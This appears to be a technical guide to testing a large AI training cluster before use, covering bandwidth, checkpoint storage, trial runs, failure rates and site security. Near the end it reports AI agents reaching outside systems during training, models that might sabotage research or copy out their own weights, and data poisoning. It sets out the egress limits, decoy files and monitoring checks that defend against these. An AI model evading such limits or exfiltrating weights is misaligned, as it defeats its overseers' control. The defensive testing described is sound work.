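A network can have a high average bandwidth and still slow down training. If 63 of 64 pairs reach 300 Gb/s and the last reaches 25 Gb/s, the average is 296 Gb/s. But an all-reduce that needs all the pairs has to wait for the last one, which takes 12 times as long as the others. Delays that are rare on each chip can also affect most steps in a large cluster. If each chip is independently delayed in one step out of 100,000, a cluster of 100,000 chips has at least one delay in about 63% of its steps. Test results should therefore include the slowest 1% of transfers and the single slowest transfer.

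Tests on an otherwise idle fabric also overestimate performance, because other customers may share the fabric and even a single job can produce several kinds of traffic at once. Khashab and colleagues trained a language model on 16 servers, then added heavy traffic from 16 others. The average training step rose from 735 to 1,180 milliseconds on ordinary Ethernet but stayed at about 667 milliseconds on NVIDIA's Spectrum-X fabric. A test of the reference cluster should run the all-reduces, the traffic between pipeline stages and a checkpoint at the same time.

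The test should include failed links because the run will have to cope with them. Salpekar and colleagues report that switches and cables caused 5.3% of the interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs. If the same share applied to the roughly 5,100 failures expected in the 64-day run, network faults would interrupt it about every six hours.

Technicians can switch off some links and check that speed falls in proportion to the number of links lost. When Khashab and colleagues removed 10% of the links between two layers of switches, the bandwidth of the slowest pairs fell by 11%. They also broke a server's link during a transfer. With a single network plane, the connection failed. With four planes, the hardware moved the traffic to the other three in under 3 milliseconds, while a software method took 1.08 seconds. In a simulation of 256,000 GPUs with frequent link failures, the slowest exchanges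 took 20% longer if the network adapted within 10 milliseconds and 260% longer if it took 300 milliseconds.

NVIDIA ran these tests on its own product, and the largest real cluster it used had 1,152 GPUs. The paper also acknowledges that careful tuning has made conventional Ethernet fast enough for today's training runs. A buyer can run the same tests without accepting NVIDIA's comparison of the products.

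### Reading data and saving checkpoints

Storage traffic can slow training if it shares a fabric with training traffic. The AMD cluster has a physically separate network for training data and checkpoints, which gives each server about 200 Gb/s of bandwidth to storage. Where storage shares the training fabric, technicians should test the two together.

The required storage speed depends on the kind of training data. The reference run needs only about 33 megabytes of text per second. In the earlier example for images, every eight chips need 2 gigabytes per second, so 100,000 chips would need 25 terabytes per second. Few systems offer that much. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025) gives 30 terabytes per second for the storage of Aurora, a supercomputer with 63,744 GPUs. The test should read data of the planned type in random order, from files that the servers have not recently opened,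 because servers may read recently opened files from their own memory instead of from storage.

Checkpoints are the harder storage test for a run that trains on text. Suppose the reference cluster saves its 28 TB checkpoint every 85 seconds, close to the 1.5-minute interval that MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, suggests for 100,000 chips. Storage must then sustain writes of about 330 GB/s. If training pauses during each save, and the pauses may take up only 5% of the time, storage must write all 28 TB in about four seconds. That requires 6.6 TB/s, 20 times the sustained rate.

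Keeping copies in the servers' ordinary memory reduces both figures. The chips copy their data there and continue training while the servers send it to storage in the background. Spread evenly over 25,000 servers, a checkpoint takes up only 1.1 GB per server. A second copy on another server protects against the loss of one machine. If only every tenth checkpoint goes to shared storage, the sustained requirement falls to 33 GB/s. However, a site-wide power failure would erase the copies in memory, and the run could lose up to 14 minutes of work.

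MLPerf Storage, a benchmark from MLCommons, tests both reading and checkpointing. NVIDIA (2026) explains that the benchmark replaces the model's arithmetic with a wait as long as the arithmetic would take, so a buyer can test storage before any chips arrive. The checkpoint test performs ten saves and then ten loads, and a save counts as finished only when the slowest process is done. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports the results of the September 2026 round. The table converts them to GB/s and applies them to the reference cluster.

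| System | Checkpoint writing speed | Time to save 28 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Everpure FlashBlade//EXA, 30 data nodes | 942 GB/s | 30 s |
| Azure Managed Lustre, 128 clients | 690 GB/s | 41 s |
| Everpure FlashBlade//EXA, 10 data nodes | 352 GB/s | 80 s |
| NVIDIA AIStore, best result | 143 GB/s | 196 s |

The first three could save a checkpoint every 85 seconds in the background, though the third has almost no margin. None comes close to 6.6 terabytes per second. The benchmark simulated 1,024 chips for the top result, so it provides little evidence of how the system would handle 25,000 servers writing at once.

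The round also covers only part of the market. VAST Data, WEKA and DDN, which supply many of the largest AI sites, did not take part, though StorageReview cautions that this does not mean their systems are slow. Results from the previous round are not comparable because the benchmark now simulates faster chips. A buyer can avoid these gaps by requiring the benchmark as a condition of the bid, as *MLPerf Storage* from Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, does for the lab's suppliers.

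### Restarting every server at once

A training run saves checkpoints more often than it loads them, but MLCommons points out that the whole cluster usually sits idle during a load. Loading can also be slower than saving. Everpure's largest system read a checkpoint at 632 GB/s, a third below its write speed.

How the checkpoint is loaded makes a bigger difference. Each of the reference cluster's 200 replicas needs the full 28 TB. If they all read it from storage, loading 5,600 TB at 632 GB/s would take about two and a half hours. If one replica reads it and passes it to the others over the fabric, the read from storage takes only 44 seconds. When a single replica fails at Meta, its replacement GPUs fetch the checkpoint directly from healthy ones within tens of seconds. Fetching from other GPUs does not work after a site-wide power failure, because no chip has a copy left.

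Servers also have to load their software. If each needs 20 GB, 25,000 servers need 500 TB in total, which would take another 13 minutes to read from the same storage unless the servers keep the files on their own drives. Technicians should shut down the whole cluster, restart every server at once, and measure the time until the slowest has loaded its software and its part of the checkpoint.

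## The trial training run and the decision to accept

A cluster can pass all the earlier tests and still train slowly, because those tests mostly exercise the chips, network and storage one at a time. A trial run is a real training job that puts them all under load together, along with the software that coordinates them.

The trial job has to fill the whole cluster, because some faults don't occur in smaller jobs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA B200 chips, on which the Korean developer Upstage trained a model. Tests on two to four servers found no major problem. On 60 servers, the job took more than eight hours to start instead of minutes. The software was meant to read long stretches of data in order, but the storage system received many small, scattered requests, which overwhelmed the part that keeps track of files. No single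 server's traffic looked unusual. After engineers divided the data files differently and changed the storage settings, the job started in less than eight minutes.

Developers can rehearse some of this on ordinary processors, as in the network tests. Salpekar and colleagues simulated a 100,000-GPU job and found that the replicas needed nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. They cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the real cluster later matched that time. Such a rehearsal tests only software, so it cannot find an overheating chip or a faulty cable.

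### Choosing the job

The best model for the trial run is one that the developer has already trained elsewhere with the same code. The developer then knows how fast the model should train and has its loss curve, a record of the model's error at each step. If the loss on the new cluster departs from the old curve, some chips may be calculating incorrectly.

Familiar code also makes it easier to tell the site's faults from the developer's. If the trial used new code, the owner and the developer could each blame the other for a crash. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* examines one month of large jobs, 62 of which crashed because a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. The users' code caused 41 of these crashes and the infrastructure caused 21. Another 26 jobs hung, 21 of them because of the infrastructure.

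An older model is usually too small to train on all 100,000 chips of the reference cluster without processing more text per step, which would change its loss curve. The developer could instead train ten copies at once for 12 hours, each on 10,000 chips, and compare their loss curves with the original curve and with each other. The developer could then train the planned model on all 100,000 chips for 36 hours to test speed and reliability.

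The curves will not match exactly if the chips or the order of calculation have changed, because rounding differs. The developer therefore needs several earlier runs to know how much the loss normally varies. On the same hardware, the developer can use a stricter test. After a restart, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back a few steps and check that the loss repeats down to the last bit.

A buyer without a suitable model can use MLPerf Training, a benchmark from MLCommons that measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. In the November 2025 round, NVIDIA's fastest entry took about ten minutes to bring a model of 405 billion parameters to that quality, using more than 5,000 chips. A result like this is good evidence of speed, but a ten-minute run is too short to measure reliability.

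### What to record

The assessor needs six records from the trial:

- **Step time:** the median, and how far the slowest 1% of steps exceed it.
- **MFU:** the value, with the number format and the peak throughput behind it.
- **Goodput:** the value for the whole trial, including start-up and restarts.
- **Failures:** the time, server and cause of each.
- **Recovery time:** how long training stands still before it resumes from a checkpoint.
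- **Loss:** the difference from the reference curve at the same step.

The owner and the developer have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. On one cluster over 55 days, Lablup counted 14 periods of downtime, 17 failure events, 21 failures of individual servers and 23 training sessions that ended abnormally. A contract that allows "20 failures" could be met or broken depending on the definition.

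Hangs are especially hard to count because the job reports no error. *CCL-D* (2026), a diagnostic system, treats a job as hung after five minutes, because 97% of longer hangs on its developers' cluster never recovered. If the reference cluster has 48 failures a day and a tenth are hangs, that limit would leave all 100,000 chips idle for 24 minutes a day before the hangs were detected. Meta waits only 60 seconds, or about three normal steps. ByteDance also checks the hardware directly, which reveals a crashed network card in 30 seconds instead of about ten minutes.

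### Reading a readiness report

NVIDIA's Cluster Readiness Engine automates a small version of this test. It measures communication between chips, trains a 15-billion-parameter model for a few minutes and produces a report. NVIDIA's *Validation Results* contains reports on five systems at AWS and Google Cloud, all of which passed. The table shows the main figures for eight GB300 servers (32 chips) at AWS. The engine tested the servers with and without the fast links that join servers within a rack.

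| Measure | Fast links on | Fast links off |
|---|---|---|
| Bus bandwidth in an all-reduce of 16 GB | 923 GB/s | 376 GB/s |
| Length of the training test | 3 min 49 s | 3 min 54 s |
| Average step time | 1.11 s | 1.40 s |
| Arithmetic per chip | 1.39 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.14 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Goodput | 57% | 57% |

A reader should first compare the report's server count with the number ordered. The engine can leave out some servers and list them in a separate field, so a pass may not cover the whole cluster. The report also has no field for the thresholds, so a buyer cannot tell from it how narrowly a system passed.

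The goodput of 57% would be very poor for a long run. Here it probably reflects start-up time, which takes up a large part of a four-minute test, so it can't be used to predict goodput over weeks.

The reader has to calculate MFU from the arithmetic per chip. With the fast links on, MFU is 56% if the test used 16-bit numbers but 28% if it used 8-bit numbers, because the chip's peak speed is twice as high in that format. The report doesn't give the number format, so the buyer has to ask.

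The two columns also show that a small training test can fail to reveal a weak network. Without the fast links, bus bandwidth fell by 59% but training slowed by only 18%. On four GB200 servers at AWS, bus bandwidth fell by 78% and training speed by just 6%. The report for two GB200 servers at Google Cloud gives the same bus bandwidth, 838 GB/s, with the links on and supposedly off. This is worth querying, because the setting may have had no effect on that test.

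MFU is usually lower in large jobs. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Software accounts for part of the difference. ByteDance engineers raised MFU by factors of 1.25 and 1.58 during two long jobs by improving the code. A low MFU on the first day is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the site, unless the code has already run well on the same type of chip.

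### How often a large cluster fails

Meta's Llama 3.1 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, or about one for every 51,000 of its roughly 21 million chip-hours. Dividing 51,000 by the number of chips in a cluster gives the expected hours between interruptions. At this rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Other clusters have quite different interruption rates.

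| Cluster | Chip-hours per failure | Time between failures on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 480 chips in use | 27,000 | 16 min |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips | 30,000 | 18 min |
| Llama 3.1, up to 16,384 chips | 51,000 | 30 min |
| Meta's later job on 32,000 chips | 83,000 | 50 min |

The last row assumes eight chips per server, because Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The rates differ partly because the sources count different things; Lablup's count includes sessions that operators ended themselves. But even within Meta's figures, the rate on 32,000 chips implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000, nearly three times the interval Meta estimated. An assessor should therefore not simply scale up a smaller cluster's failure rate in proportion to its size.

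The causes differ as well. On Meta's 32,000 chips, faults in the chips' main memory caused 23% of interruptions and devices on the servers' internal connections caused 18%. In ByteDance's study of 778,135 jobs of all sizes over three months, errors reported by the GPU software made up 36% of incidents, overloaded CPUs 11% and hangs 10%. Another 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data, which a trial should count separately because the site doesn't cause them.

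### How often to save a checkpoint

Every checkpoint may pause training, but a failure destroys all progress since the last one. The best interval balances these losses. Let P be the pause for each save, T the interval between saves, M the average time between failures and R the time to restart:

share of time lost = P ÷ T + T ÷ (2M) + R ÷ M

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the lost progress, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves and so destroys half an interval of work. The third is the time spent restarting. Only the first two depend on T, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

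best interval = √(2 × P × M)

If the reference cluster fails every 30 minutes and each save pauses training for two seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × 1,800), or about 85 seconds.

| Pause | Restart | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 90 s | 30 min | 85 s | about 10% |
| 10 s | 3 min | 30 min | 190 s | about 20% |
| 2 s | 90 s | 18 min | 66 s | about 14% |
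| 10 s | 3 min | 18 min | 147 s | about 30% |

The formula assumes that the interval is much shorter than the time between failures and that failures are equally likely at any moment. Lablup's data fit the formula fairly well. During most of the training, sessions saved every 2.2 hours and lost 0.98 hours per failure on average, a little less than half the interval. The exact interval matters little near the best value. In the last phase, the interval was 40% longer than the formula recommends, which raised the overhead from saving and lost progress from 1.72% to 1.82%.

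A two-second pause is realistic. On 16,384 GPUs, ByteDance's engineers measured a pause of 13 seconds for ordinary saving and 0.02 seconds for saving to the servers' memory in the background.

Restarting in 90 seconds is much harder at this scale. On 16,384 GPUs, ByteDance needed 65 seconds to restart a job on the same servers after a code change, and almost 13 minutes when it requeued the whole job. Meta's restarts took ten minutes even with spare servers on standby. Letting the healthy replicas continue cut the stall to three minutes and left 80% of the time for training. At a goodput of 80% instead of the planned 90%, the reference run would take about 72 days and miss its 70-day deadline.

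CoreWeave's *Why Distributed Training Fails at Scale* puts average goodput across the industry at about 90%. This figure comes from a vendor that rents out AI clusters, and few clusters in the industry have close to 100,000 chips, so 90% is not a safe assumption for the reference cluster.

Spare servers have to be free when a failure occurs. ByteDance keeps enough ready to cover 99% of cases, which it calculates as four for a job on 1,024 servers. Lablup's cluster had three spares, but operators often gave them other work. Some restarts then failed because the job needed 60 servers and fewer were free. Automatic restarts also need a limit. One job on that cluster failed 30 times in a row because nobody had fixed the underlying fault.

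### How long the trial must last

The number of failures in a trial determines how precisely an assessor can estimate the failure rate. If failures are independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

margin of error = 2 ÷ √(number of failures)

At one failure every half hour, a 48-hour trial on 100,000 chips produces about 96 failures, enough for the assessor to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Halving this margin would take eight days. At the same failure rate per chip, 48 hours on 1,000 chips produces about one failure, which is too few to estimate the rate well. A normal cluster of that size has a 38% chance of no failures in that time, and one that fails three times as often has a 6% chance. The two training tests in the NVIDIA report, on 32 chips, total about four chip-hours, so the chance of seeing a failure in them is about 1 in 12,000.

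Failures are not fully independent, so the true margin is wider. The 37 interruptions that Meta attributed to numerical errors came from only seven servers. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which a server was left out of a large job, often because operators suspected it was slow. The owner may therefore be able to lower the failure rate considerably by replacing a few servers.

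Rare faults need to be tested deliberately because few or none will occur during the trial. If switches and cables cause 5% of failures, about five such cases will occur, and the true rate could be anywhere from a third to more than twice what the assessor observes. A failure of the whole site probably won't occur. Technicians should therefore switch off a server, a network switch and a connection to storage during the trial, then restart the entire cluster.

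At $5.5 million a day, the second-hand figure used for burn-in, 48 hours on the reference cluster costs about $11 million. The developer can recover much of this by keeping the 36 hours of progress on the planned model, if the ten test copies showed no sign of wrong calculations.

### Slow servers and slow software

A job can run without failures and still be too slow. Two studies of production clusters differ on the usual cause, largely because they count different things.

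*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* counts as straggling any delay caused by some chips finishing later than others, even if those chips had more work. It covers 3,079 jobs from early 2024 on a ByteDance cluster reserved for training. Of these, 42.5% were at least 10% slower than they would have been without stragglers, and the delays wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. Faulty servers were the main cause in only 1.7% of the slow jobs, but those jobs took three times as long as they should have.

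Uneven work caused delays far more often. In 39% of jobs, most of the delay came from the last pipeline stage, which has an extra calculation. Texts of different lengths slowed another 21% of jobs. Attention requires computation proportional to the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens requires 32 times as much attention computation as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens combined.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GREYHOUND*, studied a shared cluster at Alibaba and counted only slowdowns caused by degraded components or competition for resources. Of 27 jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, 16 slowed down, with an average delay of 35%. Network congestion alone caused 13 of the slowdowns, and a combination of problems caused the other three. In one job, congestion and an overheated GPU together cut the speed to a tenth of normal. Lablup cites this result as 59% of large jobs, without mentioning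 that there were only 27. With so few jobs, the true share could plausibly be between 40% and 75%.

The causes probably differ because ByteDance's cluster had ample bandwidth and ran no other kinds of work, while jobs at Alibaba competed for the same links. If the reference cluster will have other tenants, the trial should run while they are active. If it will have none and the step time is too long, the developer should check how its software divides the work before blaming the cluster's owner.

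The pattern over time helps separate the two. Slow jobs at ByteDance were slow in nearly every step, so a sample of a few steps would have revealed the problem. The slowdowns in Alibaba's large jobs came and went, lasting 72 minutes on average, so a ten-minute test could easily have missed them.

### The decision

The developer and the owner should agree on the thresholds before the trial, when neither knows which of them the thresholds will favour. The table lists thresholds for the reference cluster alongside invented results.

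| Measure | Threshold | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU on the planned model, 16-bit peak | At least 37% | 39% | Accept |
| Slowest 1% of steps | At most 20% above the median | 12% above | Accept |
| Failures in 48 hours | At most 115 | 104 | Accept |
| Average recovery time | At most 90 s | 180 s | Accept in part: the owner must shorten it |
| Goodput | At least 90% | 84% | Accept in part: repeat after the repair |
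| MFU × goodput | At least 33% | 32.8% | Reject for the planned run until goodput improves |
| Loss of the ten test copies | All within the range of earlier runs | Nine within, one outside | Accept in part: exclude that group of 10,000 chips |

The schedule depends mostly on MFU multiplied by goodput. At 32.8%, the run would take nearly 71 days, less than a day over schedule. But the failure rate is uncertain by at least 20%, so the real delay could be greater. If the owner cuts the recovery time to 90 seconds, goodput rises to about 90% and the run takes 66 days.

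The limit of 115 failures is 20% above the expected 96. A cluster that fails at exactly the expected rate would exceed the limit by chance in about one trial in 40. A cluster that failed every 18 minutes would have 160 failures, but with the same MFU and recoveries of 90 seconds, it could finish the training run in just over 69 days. Exceeding the limit should therefore lead to an investigation, and to rejection only if the run would finish late.

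Wrong results are more serious than slow ones because they can spoil the model as well as delay it. The developer should not use the tenth group until technicians have found the cause, such as a chip with silent data corruption. Training could begin on the other 90,000 chips. With the faster recovery, the run would still meet its deadline if the tenth group joined within about 38 days.

After a repair, the test team can often repeat just part of the trial. To check the recovery time, the team can stop 20 servers one after another, which takes an hour or two. The tenth group must run the test model for another 12 hours. A change to the network or to the firmware of every server could affect all the results, so it requires a new trial on the whole cluster.

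## Assessing security before use

A cluster that trains at full speed is still unsuitable if an intruder could copy the model or sabotage the run. Load tests cannot rule this out, because an attacker looks for weaknesses the testers missed. The assessor therefore has to decide what the site must protect, and from whom, before any checks begin.

| What to protect | Possible harm | What helps most |
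|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's trained parameters) | Someone copies the model and uses it without restrictions | Limits on outgoing data |
| Training methods | A rival learns how to build a similar model | Few people who know the whole method |
| Integrity of the run | Someone alters the data, code or checkpoints | Signed code, screened data, repeated calculations |
| Availability | Someone stops the run | Spare equipment, copies kept elsewhere |

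These aims can conflict. A checkpoint stored in another city would survive a fire at the site, but it also gives thieves a second target. Training methods are also easier to take out of the building than the reference model's 4 TB of weights, because an engineer can remember a method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* therefore has a separate scale for methods. At its top two levels, a company may need isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

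### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for rating security against the theft of weights comes from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies, and estimated which attackers could carry out each type of attack. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, puts the number of attack types at 38 in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

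| Level | Attackers the site should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations of the most capable states |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations |

The gap between the security levels is large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacking operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

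RAND's security levels depend on expert judgement, and its feasibility scores are rough averages of opinions that sometimes differed widely. The levels also cover only the theft or imitation of weights, so an SL3 rating is not evidence that a site can resist sabotage.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks SL3 down into 262 controls, or individual security measures, against the 31 types of attack that RAND considers most feasible. RAND expects an organisation could introduce the controls in 6 to 12 months.

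The reference run lasts only 64 days, which is too short for the site to raise its security level if the model turns out halfway through to be far more capable than expected. The developer would then have to pause or continue with too little protection. It should therefore choose a security level that matches the upper end of its forecast of the model's abilities, the same forecast that a safety case before training relies on.

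### What SL5 demands

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, published its first draft standard in March 2026. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, all based on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. The list is shorter than the one for SL3 because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, mainly in buildings, hardware and staffing. Most controls from existing high-security standards would also apply.

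Under the draft, the whole network has no connection to the outside world. Weight enclaves within the network contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, including the training cluster. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Researchers do their other work in the rest of the network.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The effect is easy to calculate:

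shortest time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outgoing limit

The reference model's 4 TB could be copied out over a single 400-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. A limit of 63 kilobytes per second would increase this to two years. A less precise copy might be a quarter of the size and still be useful to a thief, which would reduce the time to six months, so the assessor should base the calculation on the smallest useful copy. At 4 bytes per token, the same limit allows about 16,000 tokens per second, which is enough for a research team's reports but not for a public service.

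The limit would also prevent normal training across several sites. A full set of gradients for the reference model is as large as its weights, so exchanging them once would also take two years. Larger amounts of data would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

The draft requires each chip to keep its memory closed to the server that hosts it, reject unsigned code, encrypt its links to other chips and resist tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, relies on the server's CPU for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. A site filled with GB300 chips therefore cannot meet the draft's requirements, even if the building is secure.

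RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that SL5 sites are possible today with proven technology. But these sites run only finished models, with fixed software and few connections. Developers change training code often, so RAND's conclusion does not apply to a training cluster.

The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Until that question is answered, an SL5 certificate signed only by the owner still needs checking.

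### Weaknesses that remain in a finished building

Staff can change passwords, network rules and most firmware at any time. Other weaknesses are very hard to correct once the site exists:

| Decision | When it has to be made | Why it is hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Before buying the land | The neighbours, the local law and the exposure to attack come with the site |
| Walls, floors, ceilings and openings for pipes and cables | Before construction | They have to form a closed, shielded shell |
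| Security functions of the chips | Before the maker finalises the design | Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip |
| Vetted staff | Well before opening | Vetting takes time, and few people may qualify |

A security gap found after a hall is in use can take major construction to fix. Missing shielding is one example. Electronic equipment gives off weak signals that can reveal what it is processing. The SL5 draft calls for shielded racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The reference cluster has about 1,400 racks, and every power cable and coolant pipe would have to pass through the shield without leaving a gap. Adding this shielding to a working hall would mean rebuilding much of it.

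*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by IAPS, a think tank that consulted 21 security experts, concludes that building in security features from the start is simpler and cheaper. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* adds that the measures needed to make up for a badly chosen location may be excessively expensive.

An assessor who arrives after construction can measure how much signal escapes but can't see inside the walls. The builders should therefore keep photographs and inspection records from before they closed the walls.

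### The access zone

An assessor can examine the computing environment using the four zones in Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft of NIST SP 800-239. The draft describes threats and possible remedies for each zone but sets no pass criteria, so the assessor has to turn them into tests. Comments closed on 25 September, and no final version seems to have been published by mid-November. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that a final version could be incorporated into government contracts.

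Users, administrators and data enter the site through the access zone. The assessor compares the list of approved connections with the cables and switch settings in place, including suppliers' remote maintenance links. A 2026 European specification from the standards body ETSI prohibits remote access to accounts with unlimited rights, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

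A written policy is weak evidence that these rules work. A better test is to try to log in with the account of someone who has left, or from an unapproved computer, and check that the attempt fails and sets off an alarm. If 100 random attempts of one kind all fail, the true success rate for that kind is probably below 3%. But attackers do not choose their methods at random, so this figure is of little use for judging a method that nobody tried.

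Incoming data needs checks too, because someone may have planted harmful material in it. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. The reference run's 42 trillion tokens therefore would not protect the model by diluting the harmful material.

Under the SL5 draft, all outside data stays in a physically separate area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. At 1,000 tokens per document, the reference run uses 42 billion documents. If the software flags one in a million, reviewers have 42,000 to read, which is feasible. If it flags one in 10,000, they have 4.2 million and can read only a sample. The assessor can test the software by adding harmless test documents and counting how many it catches. A good result has limited value, however, because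 Thiergart and colleagues consider even the best available screening insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

### The management zone

Every server contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server, monitor it and replace its firmware. It works independently of the server's operating system. The reference cluster has at least 25,000 of these controllers, and if they all used the same password, stealing it could expose the whole site.

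The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating the management network as the most sensitive network on the site. The assessor should check four things:

- No management controller responds to a connection attempt from an ordinary server or a customer's account.
- Every controller appears in the inventory, has its own credentials and runs an approved firmware version.
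- Administrators cannot alter or delete the logs of their own actions.
- Critical commands, such as a firmware change on every server, need a second person's approval.

Tests should cover all the controllers, because a single forgotten one may be enough to let an intruder in. Software can test them all in a few hours. To test the approval rule, the assessor can ask one administrator to attempt a harmless change alone and confirm that the system refuses it.

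### The computing zone

Firmware starts before the operating system and can control what the system sees. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the software and even the replacement of a disk. A server's own report that its firmware is sound is therefore poor evidence. Attestation provides better evidence in four steps:

1. As the device starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each piece of firmware and stores it in protected memory.
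2. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the device a random number that it has never used before.
3. The device signs the number and the fingerprints with a secret key that the maker built into it.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved firmware.

The random number prevents a device from reusing an old answer. The verifier must also check that the maker has not revoked the certificate. The verifier can check all 100,000 chips this way at every start. Some developers would use the result to decide whether a machine may receive a model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes such a system from the company OPAQUE, which releases the key to encrypted weights only after a successful attestation.

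Even when a signature is valid, the approved firmware can contain flaws, and a verifier cannot tell whether the signature came from the device or from an attacker who had extracted its secret key. Help Net Security points out that OPAQUE's public test suite checks the software's logic with made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. All 91 tests can pass without a real chip, so the assessor should ask for results from the installed hardware. Attestation can also help locate a chip, but only together with other evidence.

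The SL5 draft adds tests on a sample of chips before acceptance. Technicians check each sampled chip's attestation, try to read its memory from the server, and try to load unsigned firmware, which the chip should reject. Sampling is suited to finding faults that affect many chips. If 1% of the chips are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty chip. If someone has tampered with only ten of the 100,000 chips, the chance of including one of them is 3%. To find rare tampering, the assessor needs to check delivery records and seals, and closely inspect any chip whose history has a gap.

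An assessment of a rented site also has to consider who else uses the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in which customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against harmful code from either. Another customer might find data left in a chip's memory or slow the run by overloading a shared network.

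The assessor can test for leftover data by filling a chip's memory with a known pattern from one account, ending that job, and then searching the same chip's memory for the pattern from a second account. For the most valuable runs, the developer should insist on chips, storage and network switches that no other customer uses. Even then, the operator usually controls the management network, so the contract has to give the assessor access to it.

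### The storage zone

Storage needs as much protection as the chips because each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The reference cluster keeps checkpoints both in the servers' memory and on shared storage. The weights make up only 4 TB of each 28 TB checkpoint, so a thief would not need to copy the whole file.

The assessor checks that the files are encrypted, that the keys are stored separately, and that no one can export a checkpoint alone. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve such operations. The assessor also checks where failed drives go when they leave the building, since a repair company could receive one that still holds readable data.

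The assessor should test integrity separately by changing a few bytes in a copy of a checkpoint and trying to restart a small job from it. The software should detect that the file no longer matches its signed fingerprint and reject it. This test would not catch an error already present when the system saved the checkpoint. Deliberate changes to a calculation could look much like silent data corruption, so comparing results between chips, which reveals faulty hardware, is also useful for detecting tampering.

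### The model as a possible source of a breach

Most security tests are designed for human attackers. But in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running programs) reached outside systems while developers were training or testing them. Guo and Tomlinson therefore count agents among a site's insiders.

On 16 October three US agencies, including NIST, published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover agents that take significant actions without instruction and so break the operator's rules. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden command is not covered. The distinction matters for an investigation but hardly at all for a test of the limits on outgoing connections, because those limits should stop both kinds of agent.

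The risk also depends on the type of training. In pre-training the model has no tools, but in reinforcement learning it may run programs, so the chips that generate its answers need much tighter limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the main limits. Agents should be able to reach only approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. Operators should pay special attention to any channel that could let a model copy its weights or run unobserved.

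The assessor should test these limits from inside the environment where the agents will run, with the same permissions. A test program tries to contact the management network, the checkpoint storage and a harmless server outside the site. Every attempt should fail and appear in the gateway's log. Operators can also place decoy files that no task requires, so that any access to them shows that an agent has gone outside its limits. Finally, the assessor switches off the monitoring system and checks that the agents stop.

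The agencies recommend using AI systems alongside human testers, but only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. They expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A model becomes more capable during training, so a limit that held in the first week may fail later. The developer should repeat the tests during the run and after any change to the agents' tools.

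The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is less developed on threats from the model itself. It recognises that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out, and notes that many defences against state attackers would also help, but it leaves measures specific to this danger to a later version.

### What the NIST draft leaves out

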